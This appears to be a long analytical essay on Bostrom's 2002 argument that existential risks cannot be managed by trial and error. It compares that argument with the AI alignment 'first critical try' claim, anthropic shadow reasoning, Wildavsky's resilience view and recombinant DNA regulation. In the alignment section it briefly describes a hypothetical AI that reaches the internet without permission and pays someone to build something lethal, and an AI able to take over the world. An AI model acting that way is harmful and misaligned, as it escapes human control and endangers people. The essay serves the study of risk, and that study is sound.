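# The rejection of trial and error in early existential risk theory, and what it implies for AI alignment

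## Existential risk, trial and error, and the first-try claim

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People have learned to handle most dangers, from poisonous foods to car accidents, by running into them, suffering some harm and doing better afterwards. Bostrom argued in the same paper that nobody can handle existential risks this way, because nobody would be in a position to use the lesson. Two decades later, some people argue that whoever builds a machine far more capable than people must get its goals right on the first try. It is not obvious that this claim follows from Bostrom's, though it sounds like the same point applied to one technology.

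### Which risks count as existential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope, the number of people they threaten, and by intensity, how badly they would hurt each person. Scope can be personal, local or global, and a global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. Intensity can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least find ways to cope, however great the destruction. A terminal disaster kills its victims or cripples them permanently, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

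Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable. It would be horrible, and he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but humanity could eventually recover. He lists the all-out nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union might have fought as terminal, though he wrote only that its consequences "might have been persistent enough" to qualify. A smaller nuclear exchange, say between India and Pakistan, would not qualify. It would still be terminal for the cities that were bombed, so the classification depends on whose future is being considered.

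Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes extinction, but also the case in which a world government stops technological progress and makes itself immune to revolt, perhaps through surveillance. People would go on living under it, possibly for a very long time, but humanity would lose most of what it might have become.

Bostrom's definition does not include probability, so a risk can be existential and also very unlikely. He treated probability as a separate dimension, by which he meant the best estimate that people can make with the knowledge they have. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still called the test the first existential risk that humans had made, because the people who ran it could not be sure.

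### What it takes to learn from an error

Trial and error means acting, observing the harm, limiting it and correcting the next attempt. It does not require people to foresee anything, but it works only if someone survives to learn from the error, people can observe the error and have time to correct it, and the next case is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge illustrates all four. In 1940, wind made the new suspension bridge in Washington State oscillate until it collapsed. According to the state transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the design pushed past the limits of engineering practice but fully met the accepted theory of the day, and its designer, Leon Moisseiff, declared himself "completely at a loss to explain the collapse." The theory was incomplete, and applying it more carefully would not have revealed what was missing.

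The collapse did reveal it, or at least showed engineers where to look. Cascade PBS's *How Washington's most infamous bridge failure helped engineers prevent more* (2019) recounts that F. B. Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, watched the bridge fall and had it filmed. He then led wind-tunnel tests of new designs for the crossing, the first such tests for a suspension bridge. He concluded that the original bridge had been too light, and that wind pressure building up on its deck and its solid, eight-foot-deep girder had made it oscillate more and more strongly.

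Nobody had to act on this in a hurry. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* records that an advisory board of leading American bridge engineers studied the effects of wind from 1942 to 1954. Engineers around the world also checked suspension bridges that were already standing. Builders did not start on the replacement until 1948. It opened in October 1950 on the old piers, with the same 2,800-foot centre span, so the next case was very similar to the last. The new bridge had the damping devices that Farquharson had tested in his tunnel, and WSDOT reports that it was 58 times more rigid than its predecessor.

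Trial and error starts to fail when any of the four conditions is missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since about 2000, described several such cases in *Irretrievability* (2026). In one, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked, fuel and oxidizer vapours collected in the feed lines over eleven months of flight, unnoticed by anyone on the ground, and the mixture exploded when the engine restarted.

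Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander, also on Mars, to accept new software from Earth so that they could correct errors. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further updates could get through. The engineers had enough time to fix the mistake but no way to send the fix. A chance to correct an error therefore has to include a working way to correct it.

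Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on lessons from the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops into its path. In 1940 the Germans got through faster. The lesson of the earlier war fitted the later one badly, and France fell before it could apply a better one. A reader's comment on *Irretrievability* described all three stories as a race between how fast a system drifts off course and how fast somebody can notice and correct it. That seems a fair way to think about observation and time together, but it helps less with the question of resemblance, because a controller can react promptly and still apply the wrong lesson.

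People survived all of these failures. Yudkowsky grants that a manager who had staked a career on the Mars Observer had only one shot, but humanity did not. The same was true of the fall of France, terrible as it was. These were survivable failures, meaning failures that do harm but leave people able to study them and try again. A terminal failure is one after which humanity cannot try again, and a failure may be terminal even if a few people survive it. Under the permanent world government described above, there would be plenty of survivors, and some of them might understand exactly what had gone wrong, but they would have no way to put it right.

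### Superintelligence, alignment and the early writers

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," including creative work in science, wisdom, and social skills. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but are very bad at others, such as holding a conversation. It also excludes chess programs, however strong, because they excel in only one field.

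Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people. These can differ, because the makers may intend something bad. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, allows for this by calling a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Around 2000, Yudkowsky preferred the term "Friendly AI," meaning a system whose actions are, on the whole, benevolent and beneficial to humanity.

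In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) counted only three serious books and one major paper in the scholarly work on existential risk. The books were by the philosopher John Leslie (1996), the astronomer Martin Rees (2003) and the legal scholar Richard Posner (2004), and the paper was Bostrom's own. All four authors thought the danger was serious, but Bostrom warned that this agreement might partly reflect publication bias, because people who think a threat is severe are more likely to write books about it.

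Even fewer writers addressed AI in particular, and they disagreed. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI, and the institute only later turned to studying the dangers of such a system instead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected advanced AI to arrive and people to control it. Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the century, but he placed Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe." Burden and colleagues describe most thinking about the subject before the turn of the millennium as extremely speculative, and say more rigorous work began only in the following decade.

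Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he and David Pearce had founded in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to move beyond their present biological limits. The World Transhumanist Association published the journal until 2004, according to the *Journal History* of what is now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. In its early volumes, the roboticist Hans Moravec asked when computer hardware would match the human brain, and Robin Hanson asked what it would take to get explosive economic growth. Its readers probably needed little persuading that superintelligence was worth discussing. Those who were looking forward to it may have been less pleased to hear that it might be dangerous and that the usual ways of dealing with danger might not work on it.

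### The two claims

Bostrom stated in 2002 that existential risks leave no opportunity to learn from errors, so people must be proactive, foreseeing new threats and paying for prevention before any disaster has shown the need.

The first-try claim is that alignment must succeed at the first decisive attempt, because a failure there allows no second one.

A decisive attempt, usually called the "first critical try," is the first use of an AI system that could disempower or kill humanity if its alignment fails. Yudkowsky used the phrase in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism published in June 2022. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of his Singularity Institute.) He wrote that he would accept a powerful system with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment,"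 so he was not requiring the system to be perfect.

An attempt can also happen without an official launch. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system clever enough to reach the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble something lethal. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tied the idea to the first moment when an AI could take over the world if it chose to, and pointed out that people may not know when that moment has come.

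The 2002 principle is that after a certain kind of disaster, nobody gets to do better next time. The first-try claim is that people will at some point use a system whose failure would be that kind of disaster, and will have to get that use right without having done it before. A threat can be existential and still allow more than one attempt to prevent it. A large enough asteroid on course for Earth would be as existential as anything on Bostrom's list, but one reader argued in the comments on *Irretrievability* that it mostly sets a deadline. If rockets can reach the asteroid early, people can try to deflect it, see how far it moved, and send a second mission with the mistakes corrected. If the only defence is a shield close to Earth, which nobody can see at work until the asteroid arrives, they get one attempt, even though the stakes are the same.

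In the same passage of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that before the decisive attempt, people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems whose failures will not kill anyone. Carlsmith agreed that people can learn from failures short of an existential one, but he treated whether they can learn enough that way as a further question.

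## The case against trial and error in Bostrom's 2002 paper

Before stating the principle, Bostrom lists dangers that people have learned to handle by trial and error, including hostile tribes, droughts, smallpox, Chernobyl and the two world wars. He argues that however terrible these were for the victims, none of them decided the long-term fate of the species.

Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the rare comet or asteroid large enough to destroy the species, and certainly none that anybody could have done anything about. Neither evolution nor culture has therefore prepared people for them. He suspects that people may not take such disasters seriously enough because they have never witnessed one. He also warns that people cannot "necessarily" rely on institutions, moral norms or security policies that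 developed in response to other dangers.

Bostrom rejects trial and error without qualification. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error," he writes, and he calls such a reactive approach unworkable. He asks instead for decisive prevention and a willingness to bear its moral and economic costs.

### The argument in steps

The passage is only five sentences long and leaves some steps for the reader to fill in. At its strongest, the argument goes something like this:

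1. An existential disaster ends Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.
2. After such a disaster, nobody can use its lessons to recover what humanity has lost or to do better next time.
3. Trial and error deals with a danger by letting the harm happen and correcting the next attempt.
4. Milder disasters of the same kind are too rare, or too unlike the existential one, to teach people what they need to know.
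5. The instincts and institutions that people already have will not prevent existential disasters by themselves.
6. People can foresee at least some of these disasters and act in time to make them less likely.
7. The reduction in risk is worth the moral and economic cost of the action.

Conclusion: people should manage existential risks by anticipating and preventing them, without waiting for errors to learn from.

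Part of the case against trial and error is true by definition. The word "permanently" in Bostrom's definition of existential risk rules out recovery from an existential disaster. Trial and error requires recovering from a failure and trying again, so nobody can learn to prevent existential disasters by having one. This conclusion is certain, but it gives little guidance, because hardly anyone would propose having an existential disaster to learn from it.

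The rest of the argument depends on facts about the world and, where it concerns costs, also on values. It relies mostly on the claim that milder disasters will not teach enough. Bostrom's remark that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" can obscure this because "errors" is ambiguous. The remark is true by definition if "errors" means existential disasters. But if the word covers every mistake people make while handling something that could cause one, the remark is an empirical claim, and it is false for some risks.

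One of Bostrom's examples illustrates the difference. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every infected unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The error therefore taught people something about a possible existential risk without harming anyone. But the researchers quickly published their work, and Bostrom worries about who else might learn from it.

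Bostrom also sorts existential disasters into four categories, which differ in why people cannot learn from them. In a "bang," intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, so nobody is left to learn. In a "crunch," people live on but can never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater capacities than present humans. The permanent world government described earlier is an example. In a "shriek," some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper," a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value.

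A whimper could last long enough for many people to see what was going wrong. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to colonize space, in which those who spend all their resources on sending out more probes outcompete those who spend any on other pursuits. He thinks such a race might be impossible to stop once it began, so the only feasible remedy may be to prevent it. People would have plenty of time to notice the problem, but like the engineers who lost contact with Viking 1, they would have no way to correct it.

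It can also be unclear whether a disaster would be existential. Some people might survive an all-out nuclear war, but Bostrom is unsure whether they could rebuild. Earlier generations may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society could easily reach, although surviving records of modern technology would help. "But let's not try that experiment," he writes. If civilization did recover, the war would have been a survivable failure that people could learn from, but the principle has to apply before anyone knows whether civilization would recover.

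Bostrom does not always insist on acting early. He lists runaway global warming among the bangs, but hopes that people will have the technology to counteract it by the time it becomes truly dangerous. This is close to the reactive approach that he calls unworkable. Waiting may still be reasonable if warming is slow enough for people to notice and reverse, but only its slowness would justify this, since the stakes are as high as for anything else on his list.

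### What Bostrom concedes

In a footnote, Bostrom grants that people have experienced milder versions of some existential risks. A comet or asteroid would probably have to be more than a kilometre across to wipe out humanity, and more likely three to ten kilometres. He gives an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across hits Earth about once every half a million years. The body that caused the Tunguska explosion in Siberia in 1908 was only about 60 metres across, and it felled trees up to 40 kilometres away. Smaller impacts help people estimate how likely larger ones are, but give no practice in deflecting them. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

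Bostrom says that measures that help contain limited epidemics would also reduce the risk of an existential one. He recommends more monitoring, stocks of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. Health services presumably learned much of this from earlier epidemics, so his proactive approach to the worst pandemic relies on lessons from lesser ones. This is consistent with rejecting trial and error for existential risks, but it means that a proactive approach still needs experience.

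Other threats have to be prevented almost entirely through foresight. In 2002, Bostrom's leading example was molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. He thought a mature version could produce bacterium-sized robots that fed on dirt or other organic matter and copied themselves, and that these "replicators" could destroy the biosphere. Engineers could take precautions before any accident happened. They could avoid self-replication altogether, or make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. They could also keep the robots in sealed environments and design them so that almost any mutation would stop them from working.

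But foresight, even if it is necessary for prevention, does not guarantee that anyone will take precautions. In the most prominent case in his paper, Bostrom notes that countries could in principle use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes, but they built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert. The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

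It is also hard to know whether the foresight is any good, because nobody can check forecasts of extinction against a series of extinctions the way forecasters check their predictions against the next day's weather. Bostrom thinks people can only base their decisions on their best current estimates. He put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, while calling this a subjective opinion, and said that even one per cent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

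Bostrom suggested that a "good-story bias" may distort estimates of existential risk. People may judge a future to be plausible because they have met something like it in films and novels, and humanity's sudden extinction would make a dull film. As a result, they may underrate boring disasters and overrate dramatic ones. However, he thought the research on how people misjudge risks was inconclusive, and he warned against assuming that findings about personal risks apply to existential ones. A proactive approach therefore depends on forecasts that are unusually hard to test.

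Someone who acts on such forecasts will sometimes spend resources preventing disasters that could never have happened. Bostrom accepts this, but he does not conclude that people must forbid everything not proved safe. In another footnote, he says that acting on subjective probabilities is the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harms before they are certain of them. He warns that stronger versions can easily become too simple, for instance when they specify who must prove what before anyone introduces a risky procedure.

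Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "Maxipok," which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasts it with "maximin," which tells people to choose the action with the best worst case. Because people cannot eliminate existential risk completely, the worst case is a disaster whatever they do, so maximin would have them make the most of the time before the end or, as Bostrom jokes, start partying. Maxipok gives people a reason to make the disaster less likely, although he calls it a prima facie suggestion and says there are other moral objectives too.

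### Acting before there is a demonstration

In his discussion of policy, Bostrom lists nine features that set existential risks apart. The second, after the size of the harm, is "the futility of the trial-and-error approach." He also notes that reducing an existential risk benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so markets may do too little of it. His first recommendations are fairly mild. He calls for more research, complaining that scholars have written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks, and for an international framework through which countries can share the costs.

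Bostrom's most drastic recommendation is that states should be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively, even against a country that has not attacked anyone. To support this, he imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a large range of objects to atomic precision. People can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them, and designs for the replicators may be on the internet. Because most of the research behind the assembler is public, other laboratories will soon have their own.

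From these assumptions, Bostrom predicts that the technology will reach hostile governments, then hate groups, and perhaps eventually individuals who want to kill everyone. Sooner or later, one of them will release a replicator that destroys the biosphere. He concludes that the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until defences are in place. Countries would have to limit the use of assemblers for a time and monitor one another closely, but they would not have to ban them.

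Bostrom hopes most countries would willingly agree to adequate regulation. Others would be pressured to join, with force or the threat of it if persuasion failed. He argues that the duty to prevent humanity's destruction overrides national sovereignty in this case, and that a country that went ahead without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression even if it had used no violence. He says the intervention should use no more force than necessary, and that compensation may be appropriate for the country's people, many of whom would have had little or no part in the decision.

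The rejection of trial and error has its most serious consequence here. Democracies find it hard to act decisively before the public has seen what is at stake, but Bostrom rules out waiting for a visible demonstration because the demonstration "might itself be the end." He therefore wants people to think through the moral question in advance.

The case for pre-emptive force requires more than the claim that nobody can learn from extinction. Bostrom also has to assume that attack is easier than defence, that the technology will spread, that people know both of these things early enough, and that force is likely to work. He stipulates most of this in his example, which is fair in a thought experiment, but a real government would have to establish it and could be wrong. Earlier in the paper, he reports an argument that nanotechnology could give two rival powers strong incentives to strike first.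 States that announced they were ready to act pre-emptively might add to those incentives.

People had worried about such disasters well before 2002. Bostrom took the idea of an "active shield," a worldwide defence against hostile replicators, from Eric Drexler's 1980s book *Engines of Creation*. He also repeats reports that President Kennedy once put the probability of nuclear war at between one in three and even, and that the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, was certain that a nuclear war would happen and kill everyone. Bostrom reports these as forecasts, and does not report either man as arguing that trial and error could not deal with such a disaster.

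Bostrom's other main proposal avoids war and relies on timing. He thinks people probably cannot stop the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect regulation may be enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A diagram in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* version of the paper gives the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a global but endurable risk. Some people can break the rules on such chemicals without ruining everything, but a single breach involving replicators that spread in the natural environment could be terminal.

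What people can influence, he argues, is how quickly different technologies arrive and in what order. He calls this "differential technological development," which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he would want defences in place before many independent powers could attack. (He also wanted superintelligence early, despite listing it as a danger, because it could help with other risks.)

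The proposal to develop defences before weapons seems to follow more naturally from the 2002 paper's rejection of trial and error than pre-emptive war does. If people could recover from any attack, the order would matter much less, because they could build the defence after seeing the weapon. They need the defence first when they might not recover from the weapon's first use. But they still have to predict which technologies will favour defence, and some will help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom calls these neutral, though he favours them in the hands of countries that "we" identify as responsible. Countries would probably disagree about which of them are responsible.

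### Survival as evidence

Bostrom warns against inferring from humanity's survival so far that existential disasters are unlikely. Observation selection effects distort this evidence, because only survivors are there to observe it. Suppose life on the vast majority of Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves. If there are enough such planets, intelligent beings will still appear on a few, and all of these beings will look back on an unbroken history of survival. Bostrom concludes that in that case, past success gives people no reason to expect future success.

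Bostrom based his view that the worst risks come from advanced civilization on looking at the risks themselves. He noted that natural dangers had not destroyed humanity in hundreds of thousands of years, so they might seem unlikely to do so in the next century or two. But he added that a selection effect may be at work, and that nobody yet had a settled method for correcting it. He left open whether the record of survival supports his view.

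Eight years later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the effect. They kept the 2002 definition of existential risk but concentrated on natural disasters, such as impacts and the eruptions of supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, P is the probability that a disaster happens in a given period, and Q is the probability that humans survive if it does. They used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how likely survivors are to find the disaster in their past:

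PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the probability that the disaster happens and people survive it. The denominator is the probability that people are there to look back, either because there was no disaster (1 − P) or because they survived one (PQ).

In the example, a disaster has a probability of 0.5 and kills everyone nine times out of ten, so Q is 0.1. The numerator is then 0.05 and the denominator 0.55, which gives 1/11, or about 0.09. Among 1,000 planets, the disaster would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets it missed makes 550 planets with survivors, of which 50 have the disaster in their past.

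The true probability is thus 5.5 times what survivors would expect to see in their history. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because a disaster that nobody can survive never appears in anyone's past. They concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history when an event would certainly wipe out humanity.

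The "anthropic shadow" is the part of the record that is missing because the events in it would have left no one to observe them. If a 100-kilometre body had struck Earth in the last million years, for example, no one would be alive to find the crater. The effect matters most when people estimate a danger mainly from records on Earth and know little else about it. Astronomers can reduce it by looking for the asteroids themselves, including those that have never hit anything.

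In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but thinks it is the answer to the wrong question. The figure describes the history people should expect given a known probability of disaster, whereas in practice they know the history and want to estimate the probability. Thomas argues that with a long enough record they can estimate it directly from the frequency of past disasters, much as someone can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it many times.

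Suppose, for example, that the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and that life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving any eruption. In one world the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, and in another it is 1/11. Given that people survived, a record with only one eruption is about four times as likely in the more violent world, because survivors there tend to have had unusually few eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues described this effect.

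But the more violent world had about one chance in 700 of lasting eleven periods, while the calmer one had about a 39 per cent chance. Survival alone therefore favours the calmer world by about 280 to one. Together, the quiet history and the survival favour the calmer world by about 70 to one, just as one head in eleven tosses would favour a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair one. Thomas argues that people who find an anthropic shadow take the quiet history into account but overlook the survival.

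The general reason is fairly simple. The probability of having k eruptions in n periods and surviving them all is proportional to

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor is the chance of surviving k eruptions. It depends on k and on how deadly eruptions are, but not on P, so it does not change the relative likelihood of different values of P. Ćirković and colleagues' model of a series of disasters contains an equivalent formula.

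The force of this argument depends on what survivors have learned. On Bostrom's reasoning about many planets, they have learned that observers exist somewhere, which was almost certain anyway. Thomas thinks they have learned that Earth in particular has lasted a long time. He imagines a Martian, whose own planet was never in danger, studying Earth's history. She could surely treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth could have the same information, except for knowing which of the two people he is, and Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

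Thomas makes a similar point about survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of the group they came from. (According to Thomas, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* describes the anthropic shadow as leading to a form of this bias.) If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet, their lack of fatal heart attacks shows very little about the diet. If the researcher had instead chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100, it would show a lot. Bostrom treats humanity more like the first group, and Thomas treats it more like the second.

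Thomas admits that part of his case will be controversial, because philosophers disagree about how people should assign probabilities when they do not yet know who in the world they are. Still, his account of the model seems convincing, and anyone defending the shadow would have to explain why the Martian and the Earthling should reach different conclusions.

This makes less difference to the case against trial and error than it might seem to. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. If the risk stays constant at μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years they have, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.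 A less strict standard, which excludes any rate that would have given humans less than about a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, puts the risk below 1 in 87,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether selection effects could have misled them, and in most of their models the bias was small. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that lived long enough to do science would usually have developed it early and so have a short past, but humans have a long one. The bound fails only if science always takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks they did not need to correct for selection effects at all, because humans lasting long enough to do science is itself part of the evidence.

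They agree that long survival is good evidence about natural risks, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no similar guarantee for dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. People have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and technologies that nobody has built yet have no record at all. Those 81 years exclude only a nuclear risk above about 1 in 35 a year, by the same standard that gives a bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction.

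## The case for trial and error with dangerous technologies

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people should usually try new technologies, because they can learn much of what they need to know about them only from experience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted trial and error with "trial without error," the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. He found this demand in the work of the economist David W. Pearce (not the David Pearce who co-founded Bostrom's journal), and objected that people could never begin if they first had to know how everything would turn out.

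Wildavsky already held this view in 1979. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident had not refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the greatest risk of all (Wildavsky, 1979).

### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky distrusts the strategy he calls "anticipation," in which officials try to predict and prevent dangers before they do any damage. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes him describing it as "a mode of control by a central mind." He prefers "resilience," in which many people try things quickly and independently, and correct what goes wrong.

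*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by the sociologist James Short (1990), sets out the three ideas behind this preference. The first is that nobody can be certain in advance that an action is safe. The second is that safety and harm usually come from the same things, so banning something for its dangers also removes whatever protection it offers. The third, which Wildavsky calls "the rule of sacrifice," is that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks, because otherwise it cannot adapt to new dangers. In a competitive market, for example, some firms fail while the economy carries on.

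One of Wildavsky's examples of misguided anticipation is American personal injury law. Courts used to make people pay for harm they had negligently caused, but increasingly held them liable without proof of negligence. Wildavsky thinks this wasted money that could have made people safer, because doctors ordered unnecessary tests and companies withheld new products to avoid lawsuits. Short replies that the older law was often callous. He also complains that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society without asking who suffers from other people's errors.

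According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack either, he thinks prevention may do more harm than good. He agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he is wary of the argument that even the smallest probability of an irreversible disaster outweighs everything else, because that reasoning would let the tiniest conceivable harm stop all change.

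Wildavsky's rule would favour resilience against existential risks, because people cannot predict them well and often do not know what to do about them. But a society has to survive the damage in order to be resilient, and his own argument seems to imply an exception for disasters it would not survive. The rule of sacrifice applies to parts that can fail while the whole learns from them, and an existential disaster would leave no whole to benefit. He also says that backups work only if one part's failure does not bring down the others, and he recommends sampling the unknown in "small doses."

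Wildavsky also argues that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, because many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and because governments that monitored public health in advance deserve some of the credit for the improvement. The argument seems even weaker for existential risks, since a long record of gains from ordinary technologies is poor evidence about a technology that could end that progress.

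### Making errors survivable

The political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse looked for a way to keep learning from errors when some errors would be disastrous. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), they asked why civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They had expected to find that regulators had done a poor job, but concluded that good luck was only part of the explanation.

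They list several reasons why trial and error might not work. A mistake can affect the whole planet, do irreversible damage, or take decades to show up. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Regulators also could not closely watch all of the more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use.

Even so, trial and error worked better for pesticides than Morone and Woodhouse had expected. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural experts were advising farmers to wait to spray until their trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so. Growers learned other lessons more slowly. By the 1920s,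 some orchard soils contained more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and growers had trouble keeping new trees alive.

Morone and Woodhouse conclude from such cases that ordinary trial and error works well only when people can bear the effects of an error and get clear information about it fairly promptly. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge satisfied similar conditions. When a problem does not meet these conditions, Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing it, where possible, until it does. They advise people to protect themselves against the worst outcome first, erring on the side of caution, and then to test the most important risks deliberately, watch for mistakes, and tighten or relax the precautions as they learn.

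People can also get information faster by trying several things at once. The Manhattan Project's scientists did not have time to test methods of enriching uranium one at a time, so they pursued several together and adjusted their plans as results came in. But this only helps with delay, and if any one of the trials could kill everyone, running more of them increases the danger.

### Recombinant DNA, step by step

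Morone and Woodhouse's best example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing genetic material from one organism into another. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed the first such experiment. He wanted to insert DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in lower animals, into a bacterium common in the human gut. Some of his colleagues asked what would happen if the new genes could start tumours in people and a laboratory worker became infected. Nobody knew, so Berg cancelled the experiment.

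In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended that scientists postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they voluntarily did so. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to continue this moratorium and to follow safety rules in all other experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funded the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

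The NIH banned six types of experiment, including those that used more than ten litres of culture and those that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. It sorted the rest by how dangerous they might be. For the more hazardous ones, scientists needed laboratories with air locks, shower rooms and equipment for decontaminating the air. They also had to use bacteria so weak that any that escaped would probably die.

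Once they had taken these precautions, scientists could find out whether the danger was real. They most often used a laboratory strain of bacteria called *E. coli* K-12. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of these bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, researchers also took samples from 64 people who worked with the strain and never found it in them.

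In another experiment, investigators tried to create a dangerous organism on purpose. They put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and gave the altered bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and it caused illness much less often than the virus itself would have.

Some critics were not reassured, because the virus had reached the mice by a route that the new technique had created. In a related study, hamsters developed tumours when scientists inserted two copies of a virus at once, which could also happen by accident. Infectious disease experts who met in 1977 warned that antibiotics, starvation or diet might help *E. coli* settle in a person's gut, and called for more tests.

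Most scientists nevertheless concluded that the danger was very small. The NIH relaxed its rules for work with *E. coli* K-12 in 1978 and exempted most of that work in 1981. By the spring of 1982, it no longer prohibited any type of experiment outright.

Critics suspected that scientists had played down their doubts about recombinant DNA to keep outsiders from regulating them. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably had some effect, but they do not think it explains why the scientists agreed. The Atomic Energy Commission also funded the research it regulated, yet experts never stopped arguing about nuclear power. Morone and Woodhouse give more weight to the fact that scientists could contain the worst recombinant DNA accidents fairly well and test their fears in the laboratory. Nobody could do the same for damage to the ozone layer, because the atmosphere cannot be enclosed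 in a laboratory.

The history of recombinant DNA fits the 2002 principle better than it might first appear. Scientists acted before any disaster had shown the need, which is what Bostrom means by a proactive approach. They also relied heavily on trial and error, but they needed foresight to make it safe, and they went ahead only once they had good reason to think they could survive the errors.

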